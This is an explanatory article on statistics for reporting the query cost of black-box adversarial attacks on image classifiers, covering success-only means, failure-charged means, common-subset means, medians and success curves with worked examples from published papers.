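# How the query cost of black-box adversarial attacks is reported: averages, medians, success at a budget, and failed runs

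## What does a query-based attack experiment record?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give the wrong answer. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (2019) shows a typical case, in which the image classifier ResNet-50 correctly labels a photograph of an arctic wolf but labels a slightly altered copy "shower curtain".

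In the white-box setting, the attacker has the classifier's parameters and can calculate which pixels to change. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only send inputs to the model, for instance through a paid web service, and read what comes back. The attacker therefore has to search, sending an altered image, reading the answer, and altering the image again until the model errs or the attacker gives up. Each input sent and answer received counts as one query, and most papers on such attacks measure the effort an attack takes in queries.

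Attackers have practical reasons to limit queries, and one is money. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) estimates that a million-query attack on Clarifai's commercial image filter cost about $2,400, since the company charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand predictions after the first 2,500. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, adds rate limits and the wish to avoid suspicion. It also describes a case with no query limit, in which the model runs encrypted on the attacker's own hardware. *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) deliberately omits clock time, the obvious alternative measure, because it reflects the attacker's hardware more than the quality of the attack.

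### What counts as success, and what the attacker sees

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example, which sets a numerical limit on how much an image can be altered. Suppose the model assigns an image x to its correct class y. An altered image x̂ is an adversarial example for x if the model's highest score for x̂ goes to a class other than y, the distance between x̂ and x is at most the perturbation limit ε, and x̂ is still a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

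Distance is measured with a norm, a rule for calculating the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Many experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, use the ℓ∞ norm with a limit of ε = 0.05, so no colour value may change by more than 5% of its range, or 12.75 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. A query count means little without the norm and ε, because a tighter limit leaves the attacker less room to search.

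Success also depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds when the model outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must make the model output one wrong class chosen in advance, which is harder.

Attacks also differ in how much of the model's output they can see. A score-based attack sees the score for every class, while a decision-based attack sees only the predicted label. Suya and colleagues place a third setting between these, in which the service returns scores for only the top few classes. Scores help because they let the attacker measure progress before the attack succeeds. The attacker can track the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. The attack succeeds once the margin drops below zero. Square Attack, a score-based method, changes a randomly placed square of pixels, queries the model once, and keeps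 the change only if the margin has fallen.

When the model returns only labels, the attacker cannot see the margin and needs extra queries to make up for the missing information. In their label-only experiment, Ilyas and colleagues made 50 randomly disturbed copies of a candidate image and used the target label's rank in the model's answers as a substitute for the score. Their attack needed about 50 of these substitute scores to choose one step, or roughly 2,500 queries per step. Many decision-based attacks instead start from an image that the model already misclassifies and shrink its distance from the original. For that reason, *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, tracks the remaining distance for decision-based attacks and the success rate for score-based ones.

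### The experiment, step by step

The experimenter first draws a sample of test images. One thousand is common; Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, drew 10,000.

Next, in an untargeted experiment, the experimenter removes the images that the model already misclassifies. A classifier with 78% accuracy, such as the one that Ilyas and colleagues attacked in April 2018, misclassifies about 220 of 1,000 random images, and an attack would "succeed" on all of these without changing them. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) instead starts with 1,000 images that the model classifies correctly, one from each ImageNet class.

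The experimenter then sets a perturbation limit ε and a query budget B, both of which are the same for every image. B is the largest number of queries the attack may make on one input before the run counts as failed. Different papers write the budget as L, n or Q, and its size has ranged from a thousand to a million.

The attack runs on each image separately. It repeatedly proposes an altered image within ε, queries the model, and checks the answer. The run ends in success if the answer is wrong, or in failure after B queries without success. For each image i, the experimenter records the query count qᵢ and a success flag sᵢ, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

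*Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* (2019) defines the query count as the number of requests to the classifier's outputs for a given image, which can differ from the number of steps the attack takes. The attack of April 2018 estimates a gradient (the direction in which to change the pixels) from 50 perturbed copies, so each of its steps uses 50 queries, while a step of Square Attack uses one. A paper that plotted steps instead of queries would understate the first attack's query use by a factor of 50 relative to Square Attack.

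The experimenter also queries the model on the untouched image to check whether the model classifies it correctly. Andriushchenko and colleagues evidently don't count this query, since they report a median of one query for Square Attack against the network VGG-16-BN. That median also means that for at least half of the images the attack fooled the network on, its initial pattern of vertical stripes was enough.

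Restarts also raise the query budget for each input above the limit on a single run. In one test on handwritten digits, the same researchers ran their attack 50 times per image, with 20,000 queries each time, and counted the image as broken if any run succeeded. The budget was therefore a million queries per image.

### What a failed run leaves in the file

Let Nᵢ be the number of queries the attack would need on input i with no query limit. Under a query budget B, the experiment records qᵢ = min(Nᵢ, B) rather than Nᵢ itself, along with a flag sᵢ that is 1 exactly when Nᵢ ≤ B.

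For a successful run, the stored count is Nᵢ, the number of queries the attack needed. For a failed run with a budget of 10,000 queries, the file holds the count 10,000 and the flag 0, which show only that Nᵢ is more than 10,000. It could be 10,001 or three million, or it could be infinite because no adversarial example exists within ε or because this attack would never find one.

The last possibility is plausible. Fu and colleagues study a defense that distorts the scores a model returns but leaves every predicted label unchanged, so it removes no adversarial examples. For a randomised version of the defense, and under assumptions about the model and the size of the attacker's steps, they prove that a standard score-based attack has only an exponentially small chance of success even with unlimited queries. The attack gets stuck because it accepts only steps that appear to be improvements.

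A run that stops before the attack succeeds is an example of what statisticians call a censored observation. It gives the experimenter only a lower bound on the number of queries the attack needs. The standard example comes from medicine, where a patient may still be alive when a trial ends, so the doctors know only that the patient survived at least that long. There is no neutral way to handle censored runs when summarizing an attack experiment, and leaving them out is not neutral either.

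### The statistics and their formulas

Suppose the experimenter draws m images, the model classifies n of them correctly, and the attack succeeds on K of those n. "Total queries" means the sum of all the query counts qᵢ, with each failed run counted as B.

| Statistic | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate at a budget | K / n | Share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds a valid adversarial example within B queries |
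| Success-only mean | (sum of qᵢ over successful runs) / K | Mean query count, with failed runs left out |
| Success-only median | middle value of qᵢ over successful runs, in order of size | Half of the successful runs took no more than this |
| Failure-charged mean | total queries / n | Mean query count over all runs, each failure at the full budget |
| Queries per success | total queries / K | Everything spent, failures included, for each adversarial example found |
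| Common-subset mean | (sum of qᵢ over a set C) / (size of C) | Mean over the inputs C on which a named attack, or every compared attack, succeeded |
| Success-versus-queries curve | S(b) = (successes with qᵢ ≤ b) / n, for b from 1 to B | Success rate plotted against the number of queries allowed |
| Robust accuracy | (n − K) / m | Share of all test inputs that the model classifies correctly both before and under attack |

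Some papers print the failure rate, which is one minus the success rate. Robust accuracy is the only entry in the table with m in the denominator. When the model classifies every image in the sample correctly before the attack, as in the experiments of Fu and colleagues, m equals n and robust accuracy equals the failure rate. Their undefended WideResNet-50 kept 1.6% accuracy under the standard Square Attack, which is a success rate of 98.4%. On an ordinary random sample, images that the model misclassifies before the attack also lower its robust accuracy.

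### How the reporting conventions arose

The early papers had little censoring because they let their attacks run for so long. In December 2017, Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with a method based on natural evolution strategies (NES), the gradient estimate from random perturbations described above. They stopped unsuccessful runs only at one million queries. The targeted attack succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a reported mean of 24,780 queries. The paper did not specify whether that mean included the eight failures. If it did, they would account for 8,000 of the 24,780 queries, and the mean over the successes alone would be about 16,900.

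The April 2018 paper replaced that work. In the score-based setting, it has the same query cap, ε and success rate, but it gives a median of 11,550 queries instead of a mean. Ilyas and colleagues explained that they did not want to enforce a particular limit, as a real service might. They set a high cap, recorded how many queries each run needed, and plotted the distribution next to the median. Fewer than 1% of runs were cut off by the cap, so the distribution was a nearly complete record of how many queries the attack needed. The label-only attack, tested on 100 images, had a median of 2.7 million queries and a success rate of 90%.

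Three months later, *Prior Convictions* set the cap at 10,000 queries, a hundredth of the earlier figure. Its attacks were untargeted and therefore easier, but the lower cap still left many runs unfinished. For NES under the ℓ∞ norm, the paper reports a failure rate of 22.2% and an average of 1,735 queries, which it states covers successful attacks only. Later papers adopted this form of the success-only mean. The same table has a column, "Queries on NES Success", that averages each attack's queries over only the images that NES fooled. The researchers added this common-subset mean "for purposes of direct comparison", as a correction to the success-only mean.

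Reporting practice soon settled. By 2019, *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* described success rate, median queries and average queries as what "most frameworks" report. The query cap still varied. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) allowed 20,000 queries on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and kept the column for images that NES had attacked successfully. In the 2020 version of their paper, Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries per image "as it is standard in the literature", and computed all query statistics over successful attacks.

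*Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) leaves failed runs out of its main tables, then recomputes the mean and median in a supplement with each failure counted as 10,000 queries. The recomputed mean is the failure-charged mean. Its placement in a supplement suggests that the field tends to treat it as a secondary measure.

Those habits have lasted, but some recent work uses smaller budgets. Fu and colleagues allow 2,500 queries per image and report accuracy under attack. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) allows 1,000 and reports the success rate within the budget and the mean number of queries per successful attack, the same two measures paired in July 2018.

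### Ten inputs and two attacks

In an invented example, two score-based attacks, A and B, run on the same ten images, all of which the model classifies correctly. Both attacks have the same perturbation limit and a budget of 10,000 queries per image. A plain number is the query count of a successful run. "More than 10,000" marks a failed run, for which the number of queries needed to succeed is unknown.

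| Input | Attack A, queries | Attack B, queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 |
| 3 | 300 | 150 |
| 4 | 400 | 200 |
| 5 | more than 10,000 | 250 |
| 6 | more than 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 7 | more than 10,000 | 4,000 |
| 8 | more than 10,000 | 6,000 |
| 9 | more than 10,000 | 8,000 |
| 10 | more than 10,000 | more than 10,000 |

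## What does an average over successful attacks hide?

In the ten-input example, attack B needs half as many queries as attack A on every input that A solves. B also solves five inputs on which A uses 10,000 queries and fails. But the mean over successful attacks is 250 queries for A, which has four successes, and 2,306 for B, which has nine. Judged by these means alone, A appears to need about a ninth as many queries as B.

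The means are misleading because they cover different inputs. A's mean covers four easy ones. B's covers the same four, at 125 queries each on average, plus five others at an average of 4,050:

(4 × 125 + 5 × 4,050) / 9 = 2,306

More generally, let w be the share of an attack's successes that fall on inputs a rival also solved. Then

success-only mean = w × (mean on the shared inputs) + (1 − w) × (mean on the other solved inputs).

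Only the mean over inputs that both attacks solve gives a fair comparison. The rest of the formula depends on how many inputs one attack solves that the other cannot, and on how hard those inputs are. This is a selection effect, because an attack's own successes determine which inputs enter its average.

Improving an attack can raise the average number of queries reported for it. Suppose A's designer changes it so that it also solves input 5, in 300 queries, and nothing else about it changes. The new version is better, but its success-only mean rises from 250 to 260. An additional success raises the mean whenever it takes more queries than the current mean, and inputs that an attack used to fail on tend to take many queries.

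### A published reversal

Andriushchenko and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared Square Attack with two other attacks under the ℓ2 norm, with ε = 5 and a budget of 10,000 queries. The first, SimBA-DCT, comes from *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019). It adds a little of a randomly chosen smooth wave pattern to the image, keeps the change if the score of the correct class falls, and otherwise tries subtracting the pattern. The second, Bandits, comes from *Prior Convictions*. It estimates a gradient and carries information over from one step to the next.

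The table gives results for SimBA-DCT and Square Attack on three ImageNet classifiers. The last column covers only images on which all three attacks succeeded.

| Model | Attack | Failure rate | Success-only mean | Common-subset mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | SimBA-DCT | 35.5% | 651 | 647 |
| Inception v3 | Square Attack | 7.1% | 1,100 | 352 |
| ResNet-50 | SimBA-DCT | 12.7% | 582 | 563 |
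| ResNet-50 | Square Attack | 0.7% | 616 | 287 |
| VGG-16-BN | SimBA-DCT | 7.9% | 452 | 421 |
| VGG-16-BN | Square Attack | 0.8% | 377 | 217 |

On Inception v3, SimBA-DCT appears to need 41% fewer queries than Square Attack, but it fails five times as often. Its apparent lead shrinks to 34 queries on ResNet-50, where the failure rates are closer, and disappears on VGG-16-BN, where they are closer still. On the shared images, SimBA-DCT needs almost twice as many queries as Square Attack for all three models. Andriushchenko and colleagues explained that Square Attack's original averages were "biased by the 'hard' cases where the competitors fail".

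The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how many queries those hard cases took. On Inception v3, Square Attack solved 92.9% of the images. Based on the three failure rates, all three attacks solved between 47.6% and 64.5% of the images. Square Attack averaged 352 queries on these shared images and 1,100 on all the images it solved, so it must have averaged between 1,900 and 2,800 on the rest. SimBA-DCT's mean barely changes between the two columns, from 651 to 647, either because it had few successes outside the shared set or because those successes took about as many queries.

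SimBA-DCT's design helps explain why its mean stays low. Each pattern it adds is at right angles to all the earlier ones, so after T accepted steps of size s the change to the image has an ℓ2 length of s√T. With the step size of 0.2 that Guo and colleagues used, the change reaches the maximum allowed length of 5 after 625 accepted steps (0.2 × √625 = 5). They measured between 1.4 and 1.5 queries per step, so this takes roughly 900 queries. The attack cannot undo earlier steps, so it cannot produce a valid adversarial example beyond that point, although its official budget is 10,000 queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues saw its success rate level off for this reason.

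If the step size stayed at 0.2, SimBA-DCT's success-only mean could hardly rise much above 900 on any model, however hard the images were. A more difficult model would mainly raise the attack's failure rate. The table is consistent with this. Between VGG-16-BN and Inception v3, SimBA-DCT's failure rate rises by almost 28 percentage points, but its mean rises by only 199 queries. Square Attack's failure rate rises by about 6 points over the same two models, and its mean almost triples.

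Guo and colleagues measured SimBA-DCT on ResNet-50 without a fixed limit on the size of the change. It succeeded on 97.8% of images, with a mean of 1,283 queries. With the limit of 5, Andriushchenko and colleagues found a success rate of 87.3% and a mean of 582. The two experiments differed in other ways, including the images and some settings, but a limit that turns slow successes into failures would lower both the success rate and the mean.

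### Giving up early lowers the reported cost

An experimenter can get the same result by cutting the query budget. If attack B in the ten-input example stops at 1,000 queries instead of 10,000, it still succeeds on inputs 1 to 5 but fails on inputs 6 to 9. Its success-only mean falls from 2,306 queries to 150, below A's. B is no faster, and its success rate has dropped from 90% to 50%.

For any attack, a smaller query budget that excludes some successes lowers the average number of queries per success, because the excluded successes are the ones that took the most queries. A researcher who wants to report a low query count therefore has a reason to choose a small budget, or to design an attack that abandons difficult inputs.

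Guo and colleagues warned that one could "artificially reduce the number of model queries by lowering success rate", or by allowing larger changes to the image. They therefore ran their own attacks until almost every image had been solved, then compared query counts and the size of the changes. In their untargeted test, SimBA-DCT had both a higher success rate than Bandits (97.8% against 80.5%) and a lower mean query count (1,283 against 5,251). Averaging only over successes normally favors the attack that succeeds less often, so it probably doesn't explain SimBA-DCT's lead. This reasoning assumes that roughly the same images are hard for both attacks, because an attack could also lower its mean by solving many images that are easy for it and hard for its rival.

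Most papers print the success rate beside the mean, so readers can see that some runs failed, but this often isn't enough to show which attack is faster. Andriushchenko and colleagues also ran a targeted ℓ2 experiment on 200 images with a budget of 60,000 queries, where the selection effect may have favoured Square Attack. It had the highest failure rate of the three attacks, 33.5%, and the lowest mean, 19,794 queries. Bandits failed on 24.5% of images and averaged 20,489. The researchers acknowledged that the averages covered different numbers of successful images.

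Suppose that Bandits solved all 133 images that Square Attack solved, plus 18 more. If those 18 took close to 60,000 queries each, Bandits averaged only about 15,100 queries on the shared 133. If the 18 took very few queries, it averaged about 23,300. Square Attack's average of 19,794 is between the two, so the published figures don't show which attack needed fewer queries on the shared images.

### Comparing attacks on the inputs they share

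The usual fix is the common-subset mean, which Ilyas and colleagues calculated in *Prior Convictions* over the images that NES attacked successfully. Their attack Bandits-T is a simpler version of Bandits that reuses only the gradient estimate from the previous step. Its success-only mean under the ℓ∞ norm was 1,781 queries, which made it look slightly worse than NES at 1,735. But Bandits-T failed on 11.6% of images, while NES failed on 22.2%. On the images that NES attacked successfully, Bandits-T averaged 1,214 queries.

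If Bandits-T solved every image that NES did, its additional successes, 10.6% of the images, took about 5,900 queries each. They raised its average over successful attacks above that of NES, even though it used about 30% fewer queries on the images both attacks solved.

*Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* called this a fairer measure because a more capable attack can have a higher plain average if it succeeds on difficult images just before the budget runs out. The paper's own attack, Parsimonious, changes blocks of pixels by the full amount allowed, up or down, and searches for the best combination. The researchers tested it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a budget of 20,000 queries, against a network trained on adversarial examples to make it harder to fool.

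| Attack | Success rate | Success-only mean | Mean on images NES solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 29.5% | 2,872 | 2,872 |
| Bandits | 38.6% | 1,877 | 520 |
| Parsimonious | 48.0% | 1,261 | 247 |

The attacks rank in the same order here, but the gaps between them change a great deal. By the success-only means, Parsimonious needs just under half as many queries as NES, but on the images that NES solved, it needs less than a tenth as many. Its advantage over Bandits also grows, from 33% fewer queries to 53% fewer.

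The repair gives 250 queries for A and 125 for B on the ten inputs, which correctly shows that B needs half as many queries wherever both succeed.

Ilyas and colleagues also compared attacks at an equal success rate. For each attack, they plotted the average number of queries per success against the share of images solved so far. At 40% on the ten inputs, this means averaging the four successes that took the fewest queries for each attack, which again gives 250 for A and 125 for B. These can be different images for each attack, so the comparison doesn't require both attacks to have solved the same ones. It can't go beyond the success rate of the weaker attack, which here is A's 40%.

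### The weakest attack chooses the inputs

The common-subset mean has the same limitation, but more seriously, because the attack that solves the fewest images largely determines which ones count. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the final column covers at most 295 of the 1,000 images. Parsimonious solved 480, so the column leaves out at least 185 of its successes. If Parsimonious solved every image that NES did, those 185 averaged about 2,900 queries each and accounted for 88% of the queries it used in successful runs. Its mean of 247 queries in that column is a fair basis for comparison with NES, but a poor guide to how many queries an attacker using Parsimonious should expect to need.

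The common-subset mean also cannot distinguish two strong attacks that differ only on hard inputs. If both need 250 queries for each image that NES solves, but one needs 1,000 for each remaining image and the other needs 9,000, their common-subset means are identical.

Adding another baseline can also change the means. Suppose the ten-input comparison includes an attack C that solves only inputs 1 and 2. If the means cover only inputs that every attack solved, A's drops from 250 to 150 and B's from 125 to 75, although neither attack has changed. An additional baseline can even reverse the ranking. For example, one attack might need 50 queries on easy images and 1,000 on moderately hard ones, while another needs 100 and 500. With equal numbers of each kind of image, the second attack has the lower mean, at 300 queries against 525. Adding a weak baseline that solves only the easy images reverses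 that order, because the means become 50 for the first attack and 100 for the second.

Comparisons between perturbation limits have a related problem. Parsimonious repeats its ImageNet test with smaller limits, which make the task harder. As ε fell from 0.05 to 0.01, the attack's success-only mean rose from 722 to 2,141 queries, roughly a factor of three. Its mean on the images NES solved rose from 376 to 852, a factor of 2.3. But NES solved 80.3% of the images at the larger limit and only 48.2% at the smaller one, so these last two means cover different groups of images. Averaging over NES-solved images removes the selection effect when comparing attacks at the same limit, but not when comparing results at different limits.

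### What happens when another attack fails on the subset?

When a comparison uses only the images that NES solved, another attack may still fail on some of them. An experimenter can drop those failed runs or count each one as using the full query budget, and the two papers that made the column popular seem to differ on this.

In an appendix, Ilyas and colleagues report ℓ2 results for the classifier VGG16. Bandits solved 82.8% of the images, with a mean of 594 queries per success, and NES solved 88.4%, so both attacks must have solved at least 71.2%. For the images NES solved, the table gives Bandits a mean of 1,219 queries. If that mean covered only images that both attacks solved, Bandits would have used at least about 86,800 queries on them for every 100 images in the test. But all of its successes together used only about 49,200 queries per 100 images. The mean must therefore include other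 runs, most likely failed Bandits runs entered at or near the budget of 10,000 queries.

In the Parsimonious paper's targeted ImageNet experiment, however, the researchers seem to have left failures out of the averages. NES solved 99.7% of the images and Bandits 92.3%, so Bandits failed on at least 7.4% of the images in the NES subset. Counting those failures at the budget of 100,000 queries would have raised Bandits' mean to nearly 32,000, but the paper gives 26,421 in both columns. NES was also no longer the weakest attack in this experiment, so limiting the comparison to images it solved did little to make the other attacks' averages comparable.

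The choice matters partly because most of these attacks are random, so an attack on a borderline image may succeed quickly in one run and fail in the next. Suppose two copies of the same attack, with different random numbers, run on 100 such images. Each run has an even chance of succeeding after 1,000 queries, and otherwise it fails at the 10,000-query budget. On the images where the first copy succeeded, its mean is 1,000 queries. The second copy fails on about half of those images, so its mean is about 5,500 if failures count at the full budget. The means differ only because the images were selected by the first copy's success.

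Dropping every image on which either copy failed would make the two means equal again, as they should be, but it would still favour unreliable attacks. Suppose one attack succeeds after 1,000 queries one time in ten and otherwise fails, while another always succeeds after 1,500. On the images where both succeed, the unreliable attack appears to need a third fewer queries, because the subset excludes the nine runs in ten that failed.

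The effect of luck depends on the model. Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated Square Attack ten times with different random numbers. On an ordinary ResNet-50 under the ℓ2 norm, the attack succeeded on almost every image, and the mean was 638 queries with a standard deviation of 12. On a network for handwritten digits trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, it failed on most images, and the mean was 299 with a standard deviation of 47. They suggested that a lucky starting point may make more difference against a robust model. These standard deviations measure the spread of averages over many images, so the number of queries needed for any single image could vary much more.

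Experimenters can reduce the bias by choosing the images using one set of random runs and measuring the number of queries using another. But some of the new runs will fail, and the experimenters then have to decide how to count them.

### Recent papers

Researchers still use the success-only mean, for example Javeri and colleagues in their 2026 defense paper. Their budget is 1,000 queries, so the mean cannot exceed 1,000 however well a defense works. A defense that stopped every attack except those on the easiest images could even lower the mean, making the model look easier to attack. Accuracy under attack, which Fu and colleagues use, avoids this problem because it counts the failed runs.

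The selection effect can also arise for attacks that see only the predicted label. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) describes one such attack, which looks for a direction in which a small change fools the model. A run succeeds once the change is within ε and fails if the query budget runs out first. ADBA tests two directions at the same distance and keeps the one that fools the model, adjusting the distance if both or neither do. This avoids the binary search that earlier attacks often used to measure exactly how far they had to go in each direction. A refined version of ADBA needs about four queries on average to compare two directions.

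Wang and colleagues argue that exact searches limit an attack's success rate because they use so many queries that the budget runs out before the attack finds a good direction. If so, comparisons that need fewer queries will turn some failures into late successes. Those late successes would raise the average query count over successful runs, which could hide part of the improvement.

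## How should failed runs be counted?

Averaging over all runs avoids the selection effect, but it requires a query count for each failed run, and the experiment gives only a lower bound on that count. The right count depends partly on why the run failed.

### Why runs fail

A run can fail because the image has no adversarial example within ε, so no number of queries would be enough. In other cases an adversarial example exists but the search can't reach it, as can happen once SimBA-DCT's perturbation reaches the maximum allowed length. Some runs are still making progress when the query budget runs out. Something outside the attack can also end a run early, such as a crash, a lost connection or a defense that blocks the attacker's account.

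A success flag of 0 doesn't distinguish between these cases, but further tests can. One is to raise the budget. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) doubled the usual limit for AutoZOOM, a score-based attack that estimates gradients, from 2,000 queries to 4,000. The attack then found 17.2% more adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 and 25.4% more on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Those additional runs had failed at 2,000 queries only because the budget was too small.

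Another test is to attack the same model with full access to its parameters, known as a white-box attack. Li, Ji and colleagues (2020) introduce PPBA in *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack*. PPBA builds its changes from smooth wave patterns and favours the kinds of step that have worked before. They first ran a white-box attack restricted to the same patterns. It succeeded on all 100 test images for each of three models, with changes averaging about 2 in ℓ2 length, well below the limit of 5.

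When PPBA itself attacked Inception v3 under that limit, with 2,000 queries per image, it failed on 34.7% of a separate sample of 1,000 images. PPBA could probably have built an adversarial example for most of those images, so the likely causes of failure are the query budget and the search. Rerunning the attack with a larger budget or a different random seed would help separate the two.

### The options and their formulas

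Let p be the success rate, m the success-only mean and B the query budget. If every failed run used the full budget, these are the main options, with results for the two attacks in the ten-input example:

| Treatment of failed runs | Formula | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out (success-only mean) | m | 250 | 2,306 |
| Enter each at B (failure-charged mean) | pm + (1 − p)B | 6,100 | 3,075 |
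| Divide all queries by the number of successes (queries per success) | m + B(1 − p)/p | 15,250 | 3,417 |
| Enter each as "more than B" and take the median over all inputs | middle value | more than 10,000 | 1,125 |
| Enter each at ten times B | pm + (1 − p)10B | 60,100 | 12,075 |

Only the success-only mean puts A ahead.

The failure-charged mean is the average number of queries an attacker makes per image when stopping at B. It is a lower bound on the average number of queries the images would need, because every failed run needs more than B. It cannot exceed B, so weak attacks all have similar values just below the budget.

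Suya and colleagues printed both the mean over all images and the number of queries per success, which makes this easy to see. They attacked a digit classifier trained to resist adversarial examples, with a limit of 4,000 queries per image:

| Attack | Success rate | Mean over all images | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoZOOM | 7.5% | 3,755 | 50,102 |
| NES | 4.7% | 3,901 | 83,881 |

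NES needs 4% more queries than AutoZOOM by the mean over all images, but 67% more by queries per success. If AutoZOOM's failed runs all used the full 4,000 queries, its successful runs averaged about 730. A paper could then report the same AutoZOOM experiment as a mean of about 730 queries over successful runs, a mean of 3,755 over all images, or 50,102 queries per success.

The statistics are easy to confuse. The caption of that table defines the column of means over all images as queries per success, and readers can tell the columns apart only by doing the arithmetic (3,755 / 0.075 is about 50,000). The paper also gives its ImageNet limit as 10,000 queries per image but reports a mean of 42,310 over all images for AutoZOOM. A mean can't exceed the limit on each run, so either the limit was higher than stated or the averages are wrong.

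Queries per success is the mean number of queries over all runs, including failed ones, divided by the success rate. It can rank attacks differently from the mean. Suppose one attack succeeds on half of its images after 100 queries each and fails on the rest after 10,000 each, while another succeeds on every image after 5,500. The first attack has the lower mean, 5,050 queries against 5,500, but it uses 10,100 queries for each adversarial example it finds, almost twice as many as the second.

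An attacker who pays for queries and will accept any successful image should care about the cost per success, with failed runs included. Li and colleagues tested PPBA on 50 images against Google's Cloud Vision service, which charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries. They reported a success rate of 84% and an average of 314 queries over successes, or about $0.47 per successful run. If their general limit of 2,000 queries also applied to this test, the eight failures would have used 16,000 queries and the 42 successes about 13,200. That comes to about 695 queries, or $1.04, per success.

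The median over all inputs doesn't require a made-up number for failed runs. If more than half of the runs succeed, every failure falls in the upper half of the sorted list, where its exact query count doesn't affect the median. Attack B's fifth and sixth values are 250 and 2,000, so its median is 1,125. Attack A fails on six of the ten inputs, so we know only that its median is above 10,000.

The drawback of the median is that it doesn't reflect how many of the slower runs failed. *ParamILS* (2014), which presents a method for tuning an algorithm's settings automatically, reports that minimizing median running time produced settings that timed out on a large share of the problems, though always less than half. Minimizing the mean gave good overall performance and fairly competitive medians too. An attack designer who tunes for the median could run into the same problem.

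### Charging failures changes the order

Li and colleagues report both the mean over successes and the mean over all runs. They write that the success-only mean "gives a false sense" of attacks with low success rates, but they still consider it the more useful of the two. They also consider 10,000 queries unrealistic and set B at 2,000. The table shows their results for ResNet-50 under the ℓ∞ norm. Bandits-TD is the full version of Bandits, and "area" means the area under the success-versus-queries curve up to 2,000 queries.

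| Attack | Success rate | Success-only mean | Mean over all runs | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 68.7% | 867 | 1,222 | 812.7 |
| Bandits-TD | 84.9% | 409 | 648 | 1,352.7 |
| SimBA-DCT | 88.4% | 646 | 797 | 1,197.8 |
| PPBA | 96.6% | 427 | 481 | 1,519.6 |

Bandits-TD has the lowest mean over successful runs, at 409 queries against 427 for PPBA. Including failed runs raises the mean by 239 queries for Bandits-TD and by 54 for PPBA, so PPBA then has the lowest mean. Dividing all queries, including those from failed runs, by the number of successes gives about 763 queries per success for Bandits-TD and 498 for PPBA.

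The same reversal occurs on VGG-16. Bandits-TD averages fewer queries than PPBA over successful runs (238 versus 337), but more over all runs (454 versus 367). On Inception v3, PPBA has the lower mean whether or not failed runs are included.

When each failed run counts as B queries, the mean over all runs depends directly on B, while the success-only mean may not. If the budget were 20,000 instead of 2,000 and no more runs succeeded, the mean for Bandits-TD would rise from 648 to about 3,370. In practice, some of the failed runs would probably succeed with the larger budget, which would make the increase smaller. Means over all runs still aren't comparable between an experiment that allows 2,000 queries per image and one that allows 10,000.

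### The area under the curve is the same statistic

Li and colleagues calculated the area because runs with many queries strongly affect an average. But the area contains the same information as the failure-charged mean.

On the success-versus-queries curve S(b), a run that succeeds after qᵢ queries raises the curve by 1/n at b = qᵢ, and the curve stays higher by that amount until b = B. The run therefore adds a rectangle with a width of B − qᵢ and a height of 1/n. A failed run adds nothing, which is also what the formula gives for a count of B, since B − B = 0. Adding up all n runs gives

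area from 0 to B = (1/n) × sum of (B − qᵢ) = B − failure-charged mean.

For attack A, the four rectangles have widths of 9,900, 9,800, 9,700 and 9,600. The area is the sum of these widths divided by ten, which is 3,900, or 10,000 − 6,100. For attack B, the area is 10,000 − 3,075 = 6,925.

A long run therefore affects the area as much as it affects the failure-charged mean, and the two measures always rank attacks in the same order. The area is still useful when divided by B, because it then equals the average success rate over all budgets from 0 to B. This average is 76% for PPBA in the table above and 68% for Bandits-TD.

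The identity can also be used to check published tables. For PPBA on ResNet-50, 2,000 − 481 is 1,519, and the printed area is 1,519.6. Li and colleagues print 30 such pairs in their two main tables, and 17 of them agree to within about one query. Three NES rows under the ℓ2 norm differ by one to three queries.

The remaining ten rows have larger gaps. In all six SimBA-DCT rows, the area is five to seven queries smaller than the mean over all runs implies. The printed mean is probably slightly too low, because the success rate and success-only mean reproduce the printed area to within one query in each row. The gap is 18 to 39 queries in the three NES rows under the ℓ∞ norm, and 19 in the Bandits-TD row for VGG-16 under the same norm. In these four rows, the success rate and the two means agree, so the error is probably in the area. None of these gaps changes which attack ranks first.

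### Recovering the missing figure from older tables

Most papers print only the success rate, the success-only mean and the budget. A reader can combine them:

failure-charged mean = success rate × success-only mean + failure rate × B.

For PPBA in the table above, this gives 0.966 × 427 + 0.034 × 2,000 = 480.5, and the printed figure is 481. Rounding the failure rate to the nearest 0.1% can change the result by only about five queries when B is 10,000.

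Applied to the ℓ2 results that Andriushchenko and colleagues reported for Inception v3, with a budget of 10,000, the formula gives:

| Attack | Failure rate | Success-only mean | Failure-charged mean | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 7.1% | 1,100 | 1,732 | 1,864 |
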